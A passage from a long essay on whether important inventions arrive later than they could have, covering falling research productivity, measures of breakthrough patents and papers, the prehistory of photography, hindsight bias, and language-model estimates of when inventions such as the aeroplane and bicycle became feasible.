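Research productivity falls under all the assumptions considered here, but the 18-fold estimate depends on whose research one counts. If Bloom and colleagues weight each firm's spending by the share of its patents that concern semiconductors, the increase in research is only eightfold. A broader count gives 26-fold. Counting Intel alone gives 347-fold, mostly because Intel was so small in 1971, when it did 0.4% of the industry's research. Researchers may also duplicate one another's work, so that twice as many people don't find twice as many ideas. If output rose only with the square root of their number, an extreme assumption, research productivity would have fallen about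 fourfold instead of 18-fold.

Other fields look similar. According to Chicago Booth's summary, the number of researchers had to grow almost 24-fold for corn and soybeans, and six- to tenfold for cotton and wheat, to keep crop yields rising at the same pace. (On one of two measures for cotton, research productivity rose slightly.) In medicine, each published clinical trial on cancer was associated with more than eight years of life saved per 100,000 people in 1985, but just over one year in 2006. Research productivity also fell at more than 85% of the publicly listed American companies in the sample. The blog Nintil cites a follow-up by Böing and Hünermund (2020) that found a similar result outside the United States.

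New fields such as semiconductors and gene editing have opened since the 1930s, but they have not offset the fall in research productivity. Productivity could fall within every field and still stay constant overall if new fields kept opening, as electricity did after steam. Bloom and colleagues test this with figures for the whole American economy. Since the 1930s research effort has grown 23-fold and research productivity has dropped by a factor of 41. Most of that drop comes from the rise in effort, and less than a factor of two comes from slower growth. At this rate the economy has to double its research effort every 13 years to keep growing at the same pace.

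### What happens when research stops growing

Bloom and colleagues describe the decline with an equation in which research productivity falls as technology improves:

growth rate = *α* × *A*^(−*β*) × *S*

Here *A* is the level of technology, *S* is the number of researchers, *α* is a constant, and *β* measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. For growth to stay steady, *S* has to grow *β* times as fast as *A*. They estimate *β* at 0.2 for chips and 3.4 for the whole economy. Each doubling of transistor density therefore multiplies the number of researchers needed to sustain the same growth rate by 2^0.2, an increase of about 15%. Each doubling of the economy's total factor productivity multiplies the number needed by 2^3.4, which is more than ten.

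On this reading, improving chips was an easy problem. Research productivity fell faster per year in chips than in the whole economy, but only because chip density doubled more than twenty times while the economy's productivity doubled about twice.

The equation also suggests that if the number of researchers stopped rising, growth in the whole economy would slow gradually, to half its starting rate after about 19 years and a third after about 38. This assumes that *β* stays the same and that no new tool changes how research works, and neither assumption is safe over several decades. But the estimate does show how much the steady growth of the twentieth century depended on people putting more and more of their effort into research.

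Whether this counts as a slowdown depends on the baseline. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* on the paper calls it odd to treat exponential growth as normal. A doubling of density now adds far more transistors than a doubling in the early 1970s did, so it is not surprising that it takes more people. Density doubled about 21 times from 1971 to 2014, so the latest doubling added roughly a million times as many transistors as the first. With 18 times as many researchers, that is nearly 60,000 times as many transistors per researcher. Bloom and colleagues more or less accept the point, writing that a more accurate title might have asked whether exponential growth is getting harder to achieve.

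The essay *Draft for comment* agrees that ideas get harder to find but argues that this alone does not imply stagnation. The equation supports this, because technology can keep progressing at a constant rate if research effort rises fast enough.

Falling research productivity seems to conflict with the claim that people overlook many easy inventions, because if good ideas were easy to find, finding one shouldn't take so many more people than it used to. One possible explanation is that thousands of able people were already researching chips, corn and cancer, while the overlooked opportunities are in places where hardly anybody looks. The figure for the whole economy includes new fields too, but it can't include fields that nobody has thought of starting.

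### Unmeasured gains and better tools

The economic historian Joel Mokyr (2017), in *The Past and the Future of Innovation*, argues that Gordon relies on the wrong measure. Statisticians designed GDP for an economy of wheat and steel, he says, but services now make up 70 to 80% of value added. Tonnes of steel are easy to count, but the value of a better diagnosis or a new product is hard to measure. LED lamps last 30 to 50 times as long as incandescent bulbs, use far less power and carry no fire risk, and an index of output captures little of this. Mokyr accepts that productivity figures were always imperfect, but he claims the error is growing because the figures become less accurate as new products appear faster.

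Gordon replies that GDP missed even more before 1970. It barely reflects the spread of running water and indoor bathrooms, or the fall in American infant mortality from 22% in 1890. The consumer price index did not include cars until 1936, so official statistics left out much of the improvement in early cars. He cites the economic historian Nicholas Crafts, who found that including a money value for longer lives tripled the growth of GDP per person in both 1900–1929 and 1929–1950.

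Total factor productivity grew by 1.89% a year before 1970 and by about 0.64% a year between 1970 and 2014. For measurement error to explain the whole slowdown, statisticians would have to have missed about 1.25 points more growth a year after 1970 than before. Over 44 years, the missed growth would compound to make the economy about 70% larger than the official figures show, on top of any allowance for what the statistics missed earlier. Free maps, search and video are worth a lot to people, but probably not that much. Mokyr is more convincing when he says that productivity is a poor measure of invention, which fits the long gap between the inventions of the 1880s and the growth of the 1920s.

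In *Technopessimism Is Bunk*, Mokyr (2013) also points out that telescopes, microscopes and vacuum pumps made the scientific revolution of the seventeenth century possible, and that today's scientists have tools such as gene sequencers, synchrotrons, space telescopes and computers. They can also store and search what others have found at almost no cost. In his view, people who say the low-hanging fruit has gone forget that technology builds "taller and taller ladders".

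Better tools should raise research productivity, so the measurements by Bloom and colleagues bear on Mokyr's argument. Scientists had computers for the whole period that the figures on chips, crops and medicine cover, and automatic sequencers for much of it, yet research productivity in those fields mostly fell. There were exceptions, such as cancer research, where it rose from 1975 until the mid-1980s before falling. So tools can outpace the growing difficulty of research in a particular field for a while, but in the well-measured fields, through 2014, they usually did not do so for long. Mokyr's claim is about the future, though, and he could still be right if a good enough tool appears.

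### Counting breakthroughs in patents and papers

Gordon notes the paradox that the American patent office granted patents faster in 2006–2016 than in earlier decades, while productivity grew more slowly than in any other decade on record. A simple count of patents can't resolve this, because it gives a trivial change to a bottle cap the same weight as the transistor.

In *Measuring Technological Innovation over the Long Run* (2021), Bryan Kelly, Dimitris Papanikolaou, Amit Seru and Matt Taddy tried to identify important American patents since 1840 by comparing their wording. A patent scores highly if its text differs from earlier patents but resembles later ones, which suggests that it introduced something others then took up. The highest scorers, which they call breakthroughs, come in waves, with electricity and transport prominent in the 1880s, chemicals and electricity in the 1920s and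 1930s, and computers and communication since the 1980s.

This pattern fits Gordon's view that recent advances are concentrated in information technology fairly well, and fits Murphy's view that nothing major has come along less well. It does not look like a burst of invention that ended in 1970. But the text of patents doesn't measure how much an invention changed people's lives. If thousands of later software patents repeat a patent's new term, that patent's score rises whether or not the software was very useful.

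Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk reached a gloomier result in *Papers and patents are becoming less disruptive over time* (2023), using citations among 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents. Their CD index is based on the idea that a disruptive paper makes its predecessors unnecessary, so later authors cite it without citing the works it drew on. Each later paper scores 1 if it cites only the paper in question, −1 if it cites both that paper and one of its sources, and 0 if it cites only the sources. The index is the average of these scores. If six later papers cite only the paper, two cite both and two cite only its sources, the index is (6 − 2) ÷ 10, or 0.4.

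The average disruptiveness score for papers fell by more than 90% in every broad field between 1945 and 2010, and the average for patents fell by roughly 80 to 90% between 1980 and 2010. The averages fell because the total number of papers and patents grew so much, while the number of highly disruptive ones stayed about the same. This resembles the result for chips, where a steady amount of progress took more and more effort.

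Gaps in the database may explain much of the fall. Vincent Holst and colleagues (2024) noticed that any cited paper scores a perfect 1 if its record lists no references, because no later paper can be counted as citing its sources. Such records are more common among older papers, and many of those papers did have references that the database had lost. Holst and colleagues argue that such records drive the decline. Park, Leahey and Funk replied in 2025 that a significant decline remains when these records are excluded.

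Reference lists have also grown longer over the decades. The more works a paper cites, the more likely a later author is to cite one of them too, which lowers the paper's score even if it is just as original. So the 90% figure is unreliable, and even a smaller decline would partly reflect changes in how scientists cite.

The table sets the measures side by side. None of the series runs past 2016, so they say nothing about the past ten years.

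| Measure | Periods compared | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| British income per head against American output per hour | 1270–1700 and 2006–2016 | Much faster now, though the measures differ |
| American output per hour, % growth | 1890–1920 and 1970–2014 | About the same |
| American output per hour, % growth | 1920–1970 and 1970–2014 | Slower |
| American output per hour, absolute gain per year | 1920–1970 and 1970–2006 | Faster |
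| American total factor productivity, % growth | 1920–1970 and 1970–2014 | Slower, by about two-thirds |
| What a sleeper would find unfamiliar | 1885–1950 and 1950–2015 | Slower, but visible inventions dominate |
| Transistors per chip, % growth | Within 1971–2014 | Steady |
| Research productivity in chips | 1971 and 2014 | Down 18-fold (8- to 26-fold on other broad counts) |
| Research productivity in the American economy | 1930s and 2000s | Down 41-fold |
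| Breakthrough patents, judged by their text | 1880s, 1920s–1930s and since the 1980s | Waves, with no simple decline |
| Disruptiveness of papers, judged by citations | 1945 and 2010 | Down, by a disputed amount |

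## Photography and its long prehistory

To see whether people were slow to use what they already had, we have to date each part of an invention. Photography is a good first example because historians know fairly well who discovered what, and when.

In the 1720s the German physician Johann Heinrich Schulze showed that light darkens silver nitrate. In their *History of Photography*, Helmut and Alison Gernsheim concluded that the chemistry and optics of photography had been fairly common knowledge for more than a century before anyone took a photograph, and they called the delay "the greatest mystery in its history". McCouat, in *why wasn't photography invented earlier?*, collects the replies to the Gernsheims and doubts that there is much of a mystery. Whether he is right depends mainly on which requirement for photography was missing, and for how long.

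### What a photograph needs

A camera photograph needs four things: a projected image, a substance that changes where light falls on it, a change fast enough for a usable exposure, and a way to stop light from changing the rest of the surface once the picture has formed. Photographers call this last step fixing.

The projected image is by far the oldest of these. Light that passes through a small hole into a dark room throws an upside-down picture of the scene outside onto the opposite wall. According to Harrison (2013), in *Making History*, the Gernsheims traced this effect, the camera obscura (Latin for "dark room"), to the writings of Aristotle and the experiments of the Arab scholar Ibn al-Haytham in the eleventh century. By the seventeenth century artists had a portable version, which Distillations' *Silver and Sunlight* describes as a wooden box with a lens and a sheet of frosted glass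 on which the artist traced the picture.

For the light-sensitive substance, most early photographers used salts of silver. Silver chloride is a white compound of silver and chlorine. Light breaks it up,

2AgCl → 2Ag + Cl₂

and leaves tiny grains of metallic silver, which look dark. The bright parts of a scene therefore come out dark on the paper, and the result is a negative.

There are two ways to shorten the exposure, one optical and one chemical. If a lens of diameter *D* sits at a distance *f* from the paper, the light that a distant scene throws on each square centimetre is proportional to (*D*/*f*)². A lens of the same width that focuses at half the distance therefore gives a picture half as wide but four times as bright. The chemical way is development. Even a short exposure can leave a latent image, a change too slight to see, which a second chemical can then build up into a visible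 picture. Without development, the exposure has to last until light alone has darkened the paper enough to see.

Fixing is necessary because the white parts of the picture are still sensitive to light, so the whole picture will go dark in daylight. A fixer such as the one photographers later adopted dissolves the silver salt that light has not changed and leaves the metallic silver in place.

### From Schulze to Daguerre

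Scholars had known for centuries that some silver compounds darken in the sun, but not whether light or heat was responsible. Schulze showed that it was light by baking silver nitrate in an oven, where it did not darken. He also put paper stencils on glass jars of chalk mixed with silver nitrate, and the sun printed the cut-out words on the chalk so sharply that many onlookers suspected a trick. Distillations dates the experiments to the 1720s. The usual year is 1727, though some histories put the first about ten years earlier.

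In 1777 the Swedish chemist Carl Wilhelm Scheele recognised that sunlight turns silver chloride into metallic silver, and noted that ammonia stabilised the darkened chloride. Ammonia works because it dissolves silver chloride but not silver, as a photographic fixer must. Around the same time Jean Senebier, a Swiss pastor and botanist, found that concentrating sunlight with a lens sped up the darkening.

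Neither of them was trying to make pictures. Thomas Wedgwood, from the family of potters, began trying in the 1790s or a little earlier, and in 1802 his friend, the chemist Humphry Davy, published the results with some observations of his own. Their first attempts used a camera obscura and failed because the image was too faint to affect the silver nitrate. They then coated white paper or leather with the nitrate and placed it behind a painting on glass, and the sunlight copied the painting in shades of brown and black. But they couldn't keep the copies, because the surface soon went dark all over, even after varnishing or repeated washing. Davy ended with the hope that more chemical experiments would make the pictures permanent.

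In 1819 the English astronomer John Herschel discovered that hyposulphite of soda, which photographers now call hypo, dissolves silver salts. It was the fixer Davy had hoped for, but nobody used it on a photograph for twenty years.

Joseph Nicéphore Niépce, a French landowner, set out in 1813 to make a printing plate directly from the image in a camera obscura. Around 1816 he was working with silver chloride, but his early pictures were negatives that quickly faded, and he wanted lasting positives. He eventually settled on bitumen of Judea, a natural asphalt that hardens in light. After the exposure he washed the plate with lavender oil and petroleum, which removed the soft bitumen where the scene was dark and left the hardened bitumen where it was bright. The wash also fixed the picture, because it left no unhardened bitumen for light to change.

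Niépce used this method to make a permanent copy of an engraving in 1822. In 1826 or 1827 he put a pewter plate in a camera at an upstairs window and took the oldest surviving photograph. Sunlight strikes the buildings in it from opposite sides, which suggests an exposure of about eight hours. But History of Information's *The Earliest Surviving Photograph Taken by Nicéphore Niépce* reports that a researcher who repeated the process thought the exposure must have taken several days.

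Niépce took the plate to England in 1827, hoping to present it to the Royal Society, which turned him down because he wouldn't reveal his method. The historian of science William Ashworth, quoted by History of Information, adds that the Society was barely functioning that year. Its president, Davy, was dying, and Herschel was so disgusted with it that he refused to attend meetings. So Niépce missed the two people in England who were perhaps best placed to help him: Davy, who had published the problem of fixing silver pictures, and Herschel, who had found the answer.

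In 1829 Niépce, who had by then begun treating silver plates with iodine vapour, went into partnership with Louis Daguerre, a theatrical painter in Paris. In 1831 Daguerre found that the silver iodide that forms on these plates is itself sensitive to light. Niépce died in 1833. Two years later Daguerre discovered that mercury vapour would develop a latent image on such a plate, which cut the exposure to minutes, though often many minutes. He took two more years to find that a solution of common salt would fix the pictures.

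In 1833 the Englishman William Henry Fox Talbot failed to draw Lake Como, even with an optical aid, and wished that such images could print themselves on paper. By 1834 he was soaking paper in salt water and then in silver nitrate to form silver chloride, and laying lace and plants on the paper in the sun. He fixed the results, at least for a while, with sea salt and potassium iodide. Wedgwood and Davy had failed to record camera images because they were too faint. Talbot overcame this problem the following summer by using tiny cameras with large lenses to photograph parts of his house in miniature, but he then put the work aside.

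The announcement of Daguerre's process in January 1839 prompted Talbot to resume work on his own. Herschel, who had just started his own experiments, tried his old discovery as a fixer and wrote in his notebook that it "succeeds perfectly". Talbot and Daguerre adopted it immediately.

Daguerre's method stayed secret until 19 August. Marc-Antoine Gaudin, a partner in a firm of instrument makers, heard the details that day, bought iodine and mercury from a nearby pharmacist, and built a camera out of a cardboard box and a spectacle lens. The next morning he exposed a plate for fifteen minutes and got a dark silhouette of the buildings outside. Finding the method had taken years, but a skilled person who knew it needed only about a day and materials that were easy to buy.

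### Was anything missing?

McCouat first replies to the Gernsheims that hardly anyone knew what Schulze had found. Schulze reported his discovery to the Imperial Academy in Nuremberg, where it attracted almost no notice. His main work came out in 1745, after his death, and proposed no practical use for it. People who did know of the discovery had more often read about it in books of parlour tricks than in scientific journals. It reached Thomas Wedgwood largely by chance. A Dr William Lewis picked it up in 1763, Josiah Wedgwood bought Lewis's notebooks after Lewis died, and Thomas inherited them.

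The Gernsheims probably did exaggerate how widely the knowledge had spread. But obscurity explains only about the first half of the delay, since Scheele and Senebier were both studying the effect of light on silver chloride in the 1770s. From 1802, anyone who read Davy's report had a description of a process that made pictures and a clear statement of what was wrong with it, yet it took another quarter of a century to get a lasting photograph. Obscurity also does not change the feasibility date, because a team that happened to know Schulze's work could have started in the 1720s.

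According to McCouat, the historian Joel Snyder argues that photography had to wait for chemists to isolate previously unknown elements such as iodine and bromine, for new chemical reactions, and for Herschel's discovery of 1819. Chemists first isolated iodine in 1811 and bromine in 1826, so if photography needed all of these advances, it was invented almost as soon as it became possible.

The earliest processes needed very little of this. Niépce's view from the window contains no silver, so it needed no silver fixer. (Distillations says that he treated his pewter plates with iodine, but History of Information mentions only bitumen, and Harrison says that he used iodine in 1828, on silver plates.) Talbot's first paper pictures used silver chloride, and he could fix them imperfectly with sea salt. Daguerre's plates needed iodine but not bromine, and he had been fixing them with salt for two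 years before he heard of Herschel's method. Snyder's argument is therefore strongest for the daguerreotype, which was the first practical version, and weak for the first working example.

Scheele's ammonia weakens the argument further. Ammonia dissolves silver chloride, as Herschel's fixer does, and Scheele noticed this in 1777, 42 years before Herschel noticed the effect of his fixer. With silver chloride paper, a small camera with a wide lens, and a bath of ammonia, a team in 1777 would have had everything it needed to make a faint but lasting photograph. However, ammonia hardly dissolves silver iodide, so it would have been no use to Daguerre. Daguerre and Talbot also both had to search for a fixer, and neither settled on ammonia, which suggests that it was harder to use on a picture than in a flask.

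Common salt is an even bigger problem for Snyder's argument, because people had always had it. It is a poorer fixer than hypo, and on Talbot's paper it worked mostly by making the remaining silver chloride much less sensitive to light. But it was good enough for the first daguerreotypes. Wedgwood and Davy could have bought salt from any grocer, but they did not know it would help.

Snyder would count that kind of knowledge as a missing piece too. One discovery he considers necessary is Talbot's finding, in 1834 or 1835, that forms of the same silver compound differ in their sensitivity to light. But Talbot made this discovery while inventing photography, with materials that had been around for generations. If every discovery an inventor makes along the way counts as a precondition, the feasibility date always falls just before the invention, and no invention can ever count as late. Ignoring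 such discoveries would be just as wrong, because a team in 1777 might not have made them.

A reasonable compromise is to ask whether people trying to solve the problem with the methods of the time would probably have succeeded within a few years. Talbot had camera negatives about two years after his failure at Lake Como. Niépce, who worked alone and far from Paris, took thirteen or fourteen years from his first plans. A capable team would probably have been closer to Talbot's pace, although it would have lacked the chemistry he learned from the half-century in between.

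### Who wanted a photograph?

Geoffrey Batchen, another historian, argues that photography arrived when it did because the "desire to photograph" emerged only around 1800. The behaviour of the early experimenters fits this well. Schulze printed words with sunlight but went no further. Scheele and Senebier studied what light does to silver and other substances but did not try to capture a scene. Wedgwood was apparently the first to try, and by the 1830s Niépce, Daguerre and Talbot had all set out to capture the image in the camera obscura.

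There are earlier signs of the wish, however. Marien argues in *Photography and its Critics* that an "idea of photography" existed in Western culture from ancient times, by which she means a yearning for pictures free of distortion and of the artist's interference. That is too vague to count against Batchen, since someone could feel it without ever thinking of using chemicals. Charles-François Tiphaigne de la Roche's novel *Giphantie*, published in 1760, is harder to dismiss. In it, a traveller meets people who coat a canvas with a sticky substance, catch an image on it in an instant, and leave it in a dark place for an hour to dry. So at least one person had imagined something very like photography seventeen years before Scheele's remark about ammonia, although he presented it as a marvel and nobody is known to have acted on it.

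If Batchen is broadly right, photography better fits the strong version of the claim about slow invention, because for much of the delay nobody was trying to invent it. A lack of desire would count against the claim only if nobody would have bought a photograph in 1780. That is hard to believe, since artists used the camera obscura as a drawing aid and only the wealthy could afford a painted portrait.

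A distinction from patent law helps divide the delay into two periods. In *The Non-Obvious Problem*, Mandel points out that inventions can be hard in different ways. Some, like the Post-it note, are hard to think of but easy to make. Others, such as an HIV vaccine, have an obvious goal, but nobody knows how to achieve it. In a third group, the likely means are clear but hard to get working, as with the long-lasting filament in Edison's light bulb. Photography seems to have belonged to the first group until about 1790. After Wedgwood and Davy, it was closer to the third, and only a handful of people were working on it.

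That changed in the 1830s. When news of Daguerre's process came out in January 1839, several people announced that they had already developed similar methods on their own. There is no agreed count of independent inventors, because it depends on how good and how lasting a picture has to be. Talbot and the partnership of Niépce and Daguerre certainly qualify. Luminous-Lint's *Prehistory of photography* also lists Hercules Florence, who worked in Brazil, and Hippolyte Bayard in Paris. Herschel is a doubtful case because he began only once he had reason to think photography was possible, and knowing that makes it much easier to invent.

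Such a cluster would be surprising if photography had been equally easy to invent in every year since 1777. The two certain cases are Niépce in 1826 or 1827 and Talbot in 1835. If each success had been equally likely to fall in any year from 1777 to 1839, the chance of both falling in the last 13 of those 62 years would be (13/62)², or about 4%. This figure is rough, and choosing the 13 years after seeing the dates overstates the evidence. Still, something had probably made photography easier or more attractive by then. Snyder points to the growth of commercial manufacture and experiment. Distillations describes a Paris with hundreds of workshops, where any pharmacist stocked the chemicals. An inventor in the 1770s would have had much less of this help.

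### Hindsight

McCouat's last argument is that once people know the solution to a problem, they find it hard to imagine not knowing it, and they overestimate how easily someone could have found it. Psychologists call this hindsight bias. If it is strong enough, it may be the main reason photography's late invention seems mysterious to people who grew up with cameras, as it did to the Gernsheims.

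The best evidence on inventions comes from patent law, where courts have to decide whether an invention would have been obvious at the time. In experiments first reported in *Patently Non-Obvious*, Mandel (2006) gave people acting as jurors a description of a technical problem, based on a patent that had led to a real lawsuit. The description covered the field, the existing devices and what the inventor was trying to do. A control group read only this, while the other group read the same text plus one sentence that revealed the invention.

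McCouat gives the result as about 70% of those who knew the solution calling it obvious, against 20% of those who didn't. The gap is narrower in Mandel's own later summary. Mandel, in *A Nonobvious Comparison*, reports these figures, the first line of which pools two identical studies:

| Invention | Called it obvious without knowing the solution | Called it obvious after learning the solution |
|---|---|---|
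| A product for teaching baseball | 34% | 71% |
| A fishing lure | 23% | 54% |

In both cases, a single sentence roughly doubled the share of people who thought the invention obvious. Warning the jurors about hindsight bias and telling them to avoid it made no significant difference. So a modern reader's feeling that somebody should have thought of photography in 1780 is very weak evidence that the idea was obvious then.

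Hindsight bias distorts judgements about how obvious an invention was, but a feasibility date doesn't depend on those judgements. Whether Scheele had silver chloride and ammonia in 1777 is a matter of record. Hindsight is more likely to mislead us about the search. We know that silver, salt and a small camera lead to a photograph, so we hardly notice the other paths, such as the varnish that Davy tried. Contemporaries didn't know which path would work, and they disagreed about how hard the problem was. Davy wrote in 1802 as though it needed only a little more chemistry. Daguerre, in his first letter to Niépce, said that he too had long been "seeking the impossible".

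Courts try to avoid hindsight by looking at what skilled people did at the time. *Not So Obvious After All* (Lunney and Johnson, 2012) describes an 1897 American case about a simple improvement to sewing machine bearings. The improvement looked easy afterwards, but a "vast number of skilled workmen" had spent twenty years in the trade without finding it, and the court took this as proof that it had not been obvious. The same reasoning is much weaker for photography, because hardly anyone was looking for it in the eighteenth century. That nobody found it then is weak evidence of how hard it was.

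McCouat also cites spectacles. People were wearing them on the nose by about 1300, and over the next few centuries they tried handles, hooked caps and clamps on the temples before somebody thought of arms that hook over the ears. He takes this as a warning that solutions which look obvious now weren't obvious at the time. That is surely true, but spectacle wearers still went without a simple, useful device for centuries because nobody had thought of it.

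### When photography became possible

The answer depends on how much a team needed to already have before it started. The first three rows of the table give the time until Niépce's view from the window, the earliest known working example, and the last row gives the time until the daguerreotype, the first practical version.

| What the team needed | Available from | Counted to | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
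| Proof that light darkens silver, and common salt | 1720s | 1826–27 | about 100 |
| The same, and Scheele's remark on ammonia | 1777 | 1826–27 | about 50 |
| Herschel's fixer | 1819 | 1826–27 | 7 or 8 |
| Iodine, for a daguerreotype | 1811 | 1837 | 26 |

The lenient date, the 1720s, implies a delay of about a century, as the Gernsheims described. It also requires a strong assumption, that a team would have discovered salt as a fixer before anyone had explained why silver salts darken. The strict date, 1819, is almost certainly too late, because it depends on a chemical that none of the first three successful inventors used in their original process. It would make the wait too short to need explaining.

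The easiest date to defend is 1777, because by then Scheele had identified the dark substance and found that ammonia would remove the rest. Counting from then gives a wait of about fifty years, give or take perhaps ten, since a team would still have had to do experiments and ammonia might not have worked well enough. For roughly half of those fifty years, before Wedgwood started and again between Davy's report and Niépce's first plans, historians name nobody who was trying to take a photograph.

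## How long inventions wait after they become possible

Photography waited about fifty years if we count from 1777, but it is a well-known case partly because its lateness puzzled people. To learn how long inventions usually wait, we need a list of inventions not chosen for lateness, with the date each became feasible. Brian Potter, who writes the newsletter Construction Physics, tried to produce one in May 2026. He asked Claude, Anthropic's language model, when a skilled team could first have built each of 190 inventions, given up to five years of work, and ended up with dates for 166.

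The list is apparently the one Potter compiled a year or so earlier for *How Common Is Multiple Invention?*, an article on how often several people invent the same thing. It comes from a Wikipedia timeline whose editors try to admit only inventions with a deep and lasting effect on the whole world. Potter kept those from 1800 to 1970, because records of earlier efforts are less complete and historians may not yet have studied the later ones. Because the list was selected for importance rather than lateness, unlike Crawford's collection, it can be used to estimate what share of important inventions came late.

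### Two standards

Potter used two standards to date when each invention became possible. The first is the earliest plausible date, when a skilled team might just have managed it, and the second is the date from which it would have been straightforward. Of the inventions, 64% appeared within 50 years of the first date and 90% within 50 years of the second.

The share of important inventions that waited more than 50 years is either about a third or a tenth, depending on the standard used. Some forty inventions count as late by only one of the two standards. Photography is also on the list, and its wait would be almost exactly 50 years.

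Tabarrok, on Marginal Revolution, finds the results reassuring, which is fair given the 90% figure. They are less reassuring by the looser standard, under which 18% of the inventions waited more than a century and eight waited more than a thousand years. Tabarrok names the stethoscope, general anaesthesia and reinforced concrete as very far behind their time. He considers canning and the Jacquard loom, which wove patterns from punched cards, slightly less late.

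Chance alone can't explain the longest of these waits. If every invention on the list had the same probability of being invented each year, that probability would have to be about 2% for 64% of them to appear within 50 years. The table compares what that rate implies with what Potter found.

| Wait since the earliest plausible date | Potter's result | Implied by one rate for all |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 50 years | 64% | 64% |
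| Over a century | 18%, about 30 inventions | 13%, about 22 inventions |
| Over a millennium | 8 inventions | None |

If the chance of someone taking up an opportunity is 2% a year, the chance of it lasting a thousand years is less than one in a hundred million. So either the eight dates are badly wrong, or opportunities differ enormously, and people take up most of them within decades but overlook a few almost indefinitely. The strong version of the claim about slow invention depends on those few being real, so the accuracy of the dates matters a good deal.

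### How to check a feasibility date

A language model is trained on accounts of how each invention happened, which could bias the dates it gives in either direction. Hindsight bias would make the dates too early. But these accounts also describe the parts that the inventor happened to use, and if the model treats all of those parts as necessary, its date will be too late.

Crawford's rule of checking every part, material and manufacturing process guards against setting the date an invention became possible too early. On The Roots of Progress, he also describes the best evidence that an invention could not have come sooner. People must have badly wanted it, and several must have tried to build it, some of them with machines that worked. The machine that succeeded must differ measurably from those machines, and a new technology must explain the difference.

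Crawford's example is the computer. The Harvard Mark I, which ran on magnetic relays, worked and got some press. ENIAC, completed in 1945, used vacuum tubes instead and was about 600 times as fast at division and over 2,000 times as fast at multiplication. Crawford is therefore confident that nobody could have built a practical computer before the vacuum tube amplifier of 1907. He is less sure whether anyone could have built one during the next 38 years. ENIAC contained more than 17,000 tubes, and perhaps earlier tubes would have failed too often. But he knows of no attempt at a fully electronic computer that failed for that reason, so the idea may have been all that was missing.

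Failed attempts are the most useful check on estimates of when an invention became feasible. If skilled people tried hard to build something after that date and couldn't, the date is probably too early. Crawford reasons similarly about Hero's spinning ball, a simple steam turbine. Engineers in the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries wanted steam power enough to build piston engines so large that each needed its own shed. If a small turbine like Hero's could have provided that power, one of them would surely have gone back to it.

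### The Wright Flyer

The study's date for when the aeroplane became possible, the late 1880s, is fairly sound. It depends on when engines became light enough, which Tabarrok places around 1880.

The Wright brothers built most of their 1903 machine from wood, cloth and wire, none of which was new. Chains like those on a bicycle drove the propellers. The brothers measured lift in a small wind tunnel, a device that dates from 1871. The petrol engines of the 1880s were still much too heavy, so 1880 looks early as a date for when the aeroplane became possible, but a team could have used steam. In 1890 the French engineer Clément Ader got a steam-driven machine to hop about fifty metres, barely off the ground and with no proper means of steering.

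Engines probably did not hold people back after Ader. Samuel Langley's full-sized aeroplane had more than four times the power of the Wrights', and it fell into the Potomac twice in late 1903. The Wrights had concentrated on controlling an aircraft in flight, which most of their rivals had neglected. They began in 1899 and flew in December 1903, a little under five years later, which is about as long as Potter allows his imaginary team. A team that started in 1888 might have needed longer, because it would have lacked the gliding experience that Otto Lilienthal gathered in the 1890s. Still, a feasibility date of around 1890 seems reasonable, which makes the wait ten to fifteen years.

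The wait for the aeroplane is only about two years longer if we measure it to the first useful aeroplane instead of the first working one. The Wright brothers' longest flight in 1903 lasted 59 seconds. By October 1905 they could stay up for more than half an hour.

### The bicycle

How long the bicycle took to arrive depends largely on what counts as a bicycle. In 1817 the German inventor Karl von Drais built a wooden machine with two wheels in line. The rider steered with the front wheel and pushed himself along with his feet. According to IEEE Spectrum's *It Took the Bicycle 200 Years to Find Its Way*, Drais covered nearly 16 kilometres in little more than an hour, faster than a typical horse-drawn carriage. The machine worked, but it was heavy and clumsy, few roads were hard enough for it, and nobody found a better way to drive it until the 1860s.

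Crawford (2019) reviewed the technologies whose absence might have delayed the bicycle. Cheap steel, hollow metal tubes and wire-spoked wheels all arrived or improved during the nineteenth century. Vulcanised rubber dates from 1839, and inflatable tyres came into use in the late 1880s. He concluded that a practical and affordable bicycle may have needed these, but that an experimenter did not. A frame can be wooden, a wheel can have a metal rim, and belts can replace chains. Some early builders used treadles or levers instead of pedals.

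Readers told Crawford that he had given manufacturing too little weight, and he added a note to that effect to *Why did it take so long*, his list of late inventions on The Roots of Progress. The note describes the bearings that Nick Szabo had pointed out just as brass bearings, but Crawford calls them ball bearings in his essay on standards of evidence. The difference moves the feasibility date by more than a thousand years. If Drais used plain brass sleeves around the axles, a Roman metalworker could have made them, but if he needed balls running in a groove, a more natural starting point is 1794, when the Welsh ironmaster Philip Vaughan patented them for carriage axles.

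The table shows some of the waits that result from choosing a different machine or a different part that it supposedly had to wait for.

| What counts as a bicycle | Last thing it needed | First built | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two wheels, pushed with the feet | Brass sleeves, known to the Romans | 1817 | Over 1,000 years |
| Two wheels, pushed with the feet | Ball bearings, 1794 | 1817 | 23 years |
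| Pedals on the front wheel | Drais's machine, 1817 | 1860s | Almost 50 years |
| Chain drive and two similar wheels | Vulcanised rubber, 1839 | 1885 | 46 years |
| Chain drive and two similar wheels | A good roller chain, 1880 | 1885 | 5 years |

The middle wait, between Drais's machine and the addition of cranks, is the hardest to explain away. Cranks existed by the Middle Ages at the latest, and anyone who owned one of Drais's machines in 1820 could have tried fitting a pair to the front wheel. One can easily argue that the other waits were either short or long. A useful bicycle also depended on roads, since hard ones would have helped riders as much as better wheels.

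Dating an invention from its last component can also hide a delay in the component itself. Robert Thomson, a Scottish engineer, patented an air-filled tyre in 1845, but hardly anyone used it. John Dunlop invented it again in 1888. If air-filled tyres were essential to a comfortable bicycle, then the comfortable bicycle followed promptly after Dunlop's tyre. But a count that starts in 1888 leaves out the more than forty years by which the tyre itself was late. The same thing happens wherever the model dated an invention on Potter's list from a component that was itself overdue. Over a chain of inventions, the total delay could be much longer than any single entry suggests.

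### What the imaginary team knows

The answer also depends on what we let the team know at the start. Isegoria's *Every physical element of Edison’s 1877 tinfoil phonograph was within reach* (2025) reproduces ChatGPT's estimate that someone who understood the basic principles could first have built a phonograph near the end of the fifteenth century. A drawing from 1483 shows a lathe that could have moved a needle slowly along a turning cylinder, and beeswax and thin membranes were easy to get. By this estimate, Edison's 1877 phonograph was almost four centuries late.

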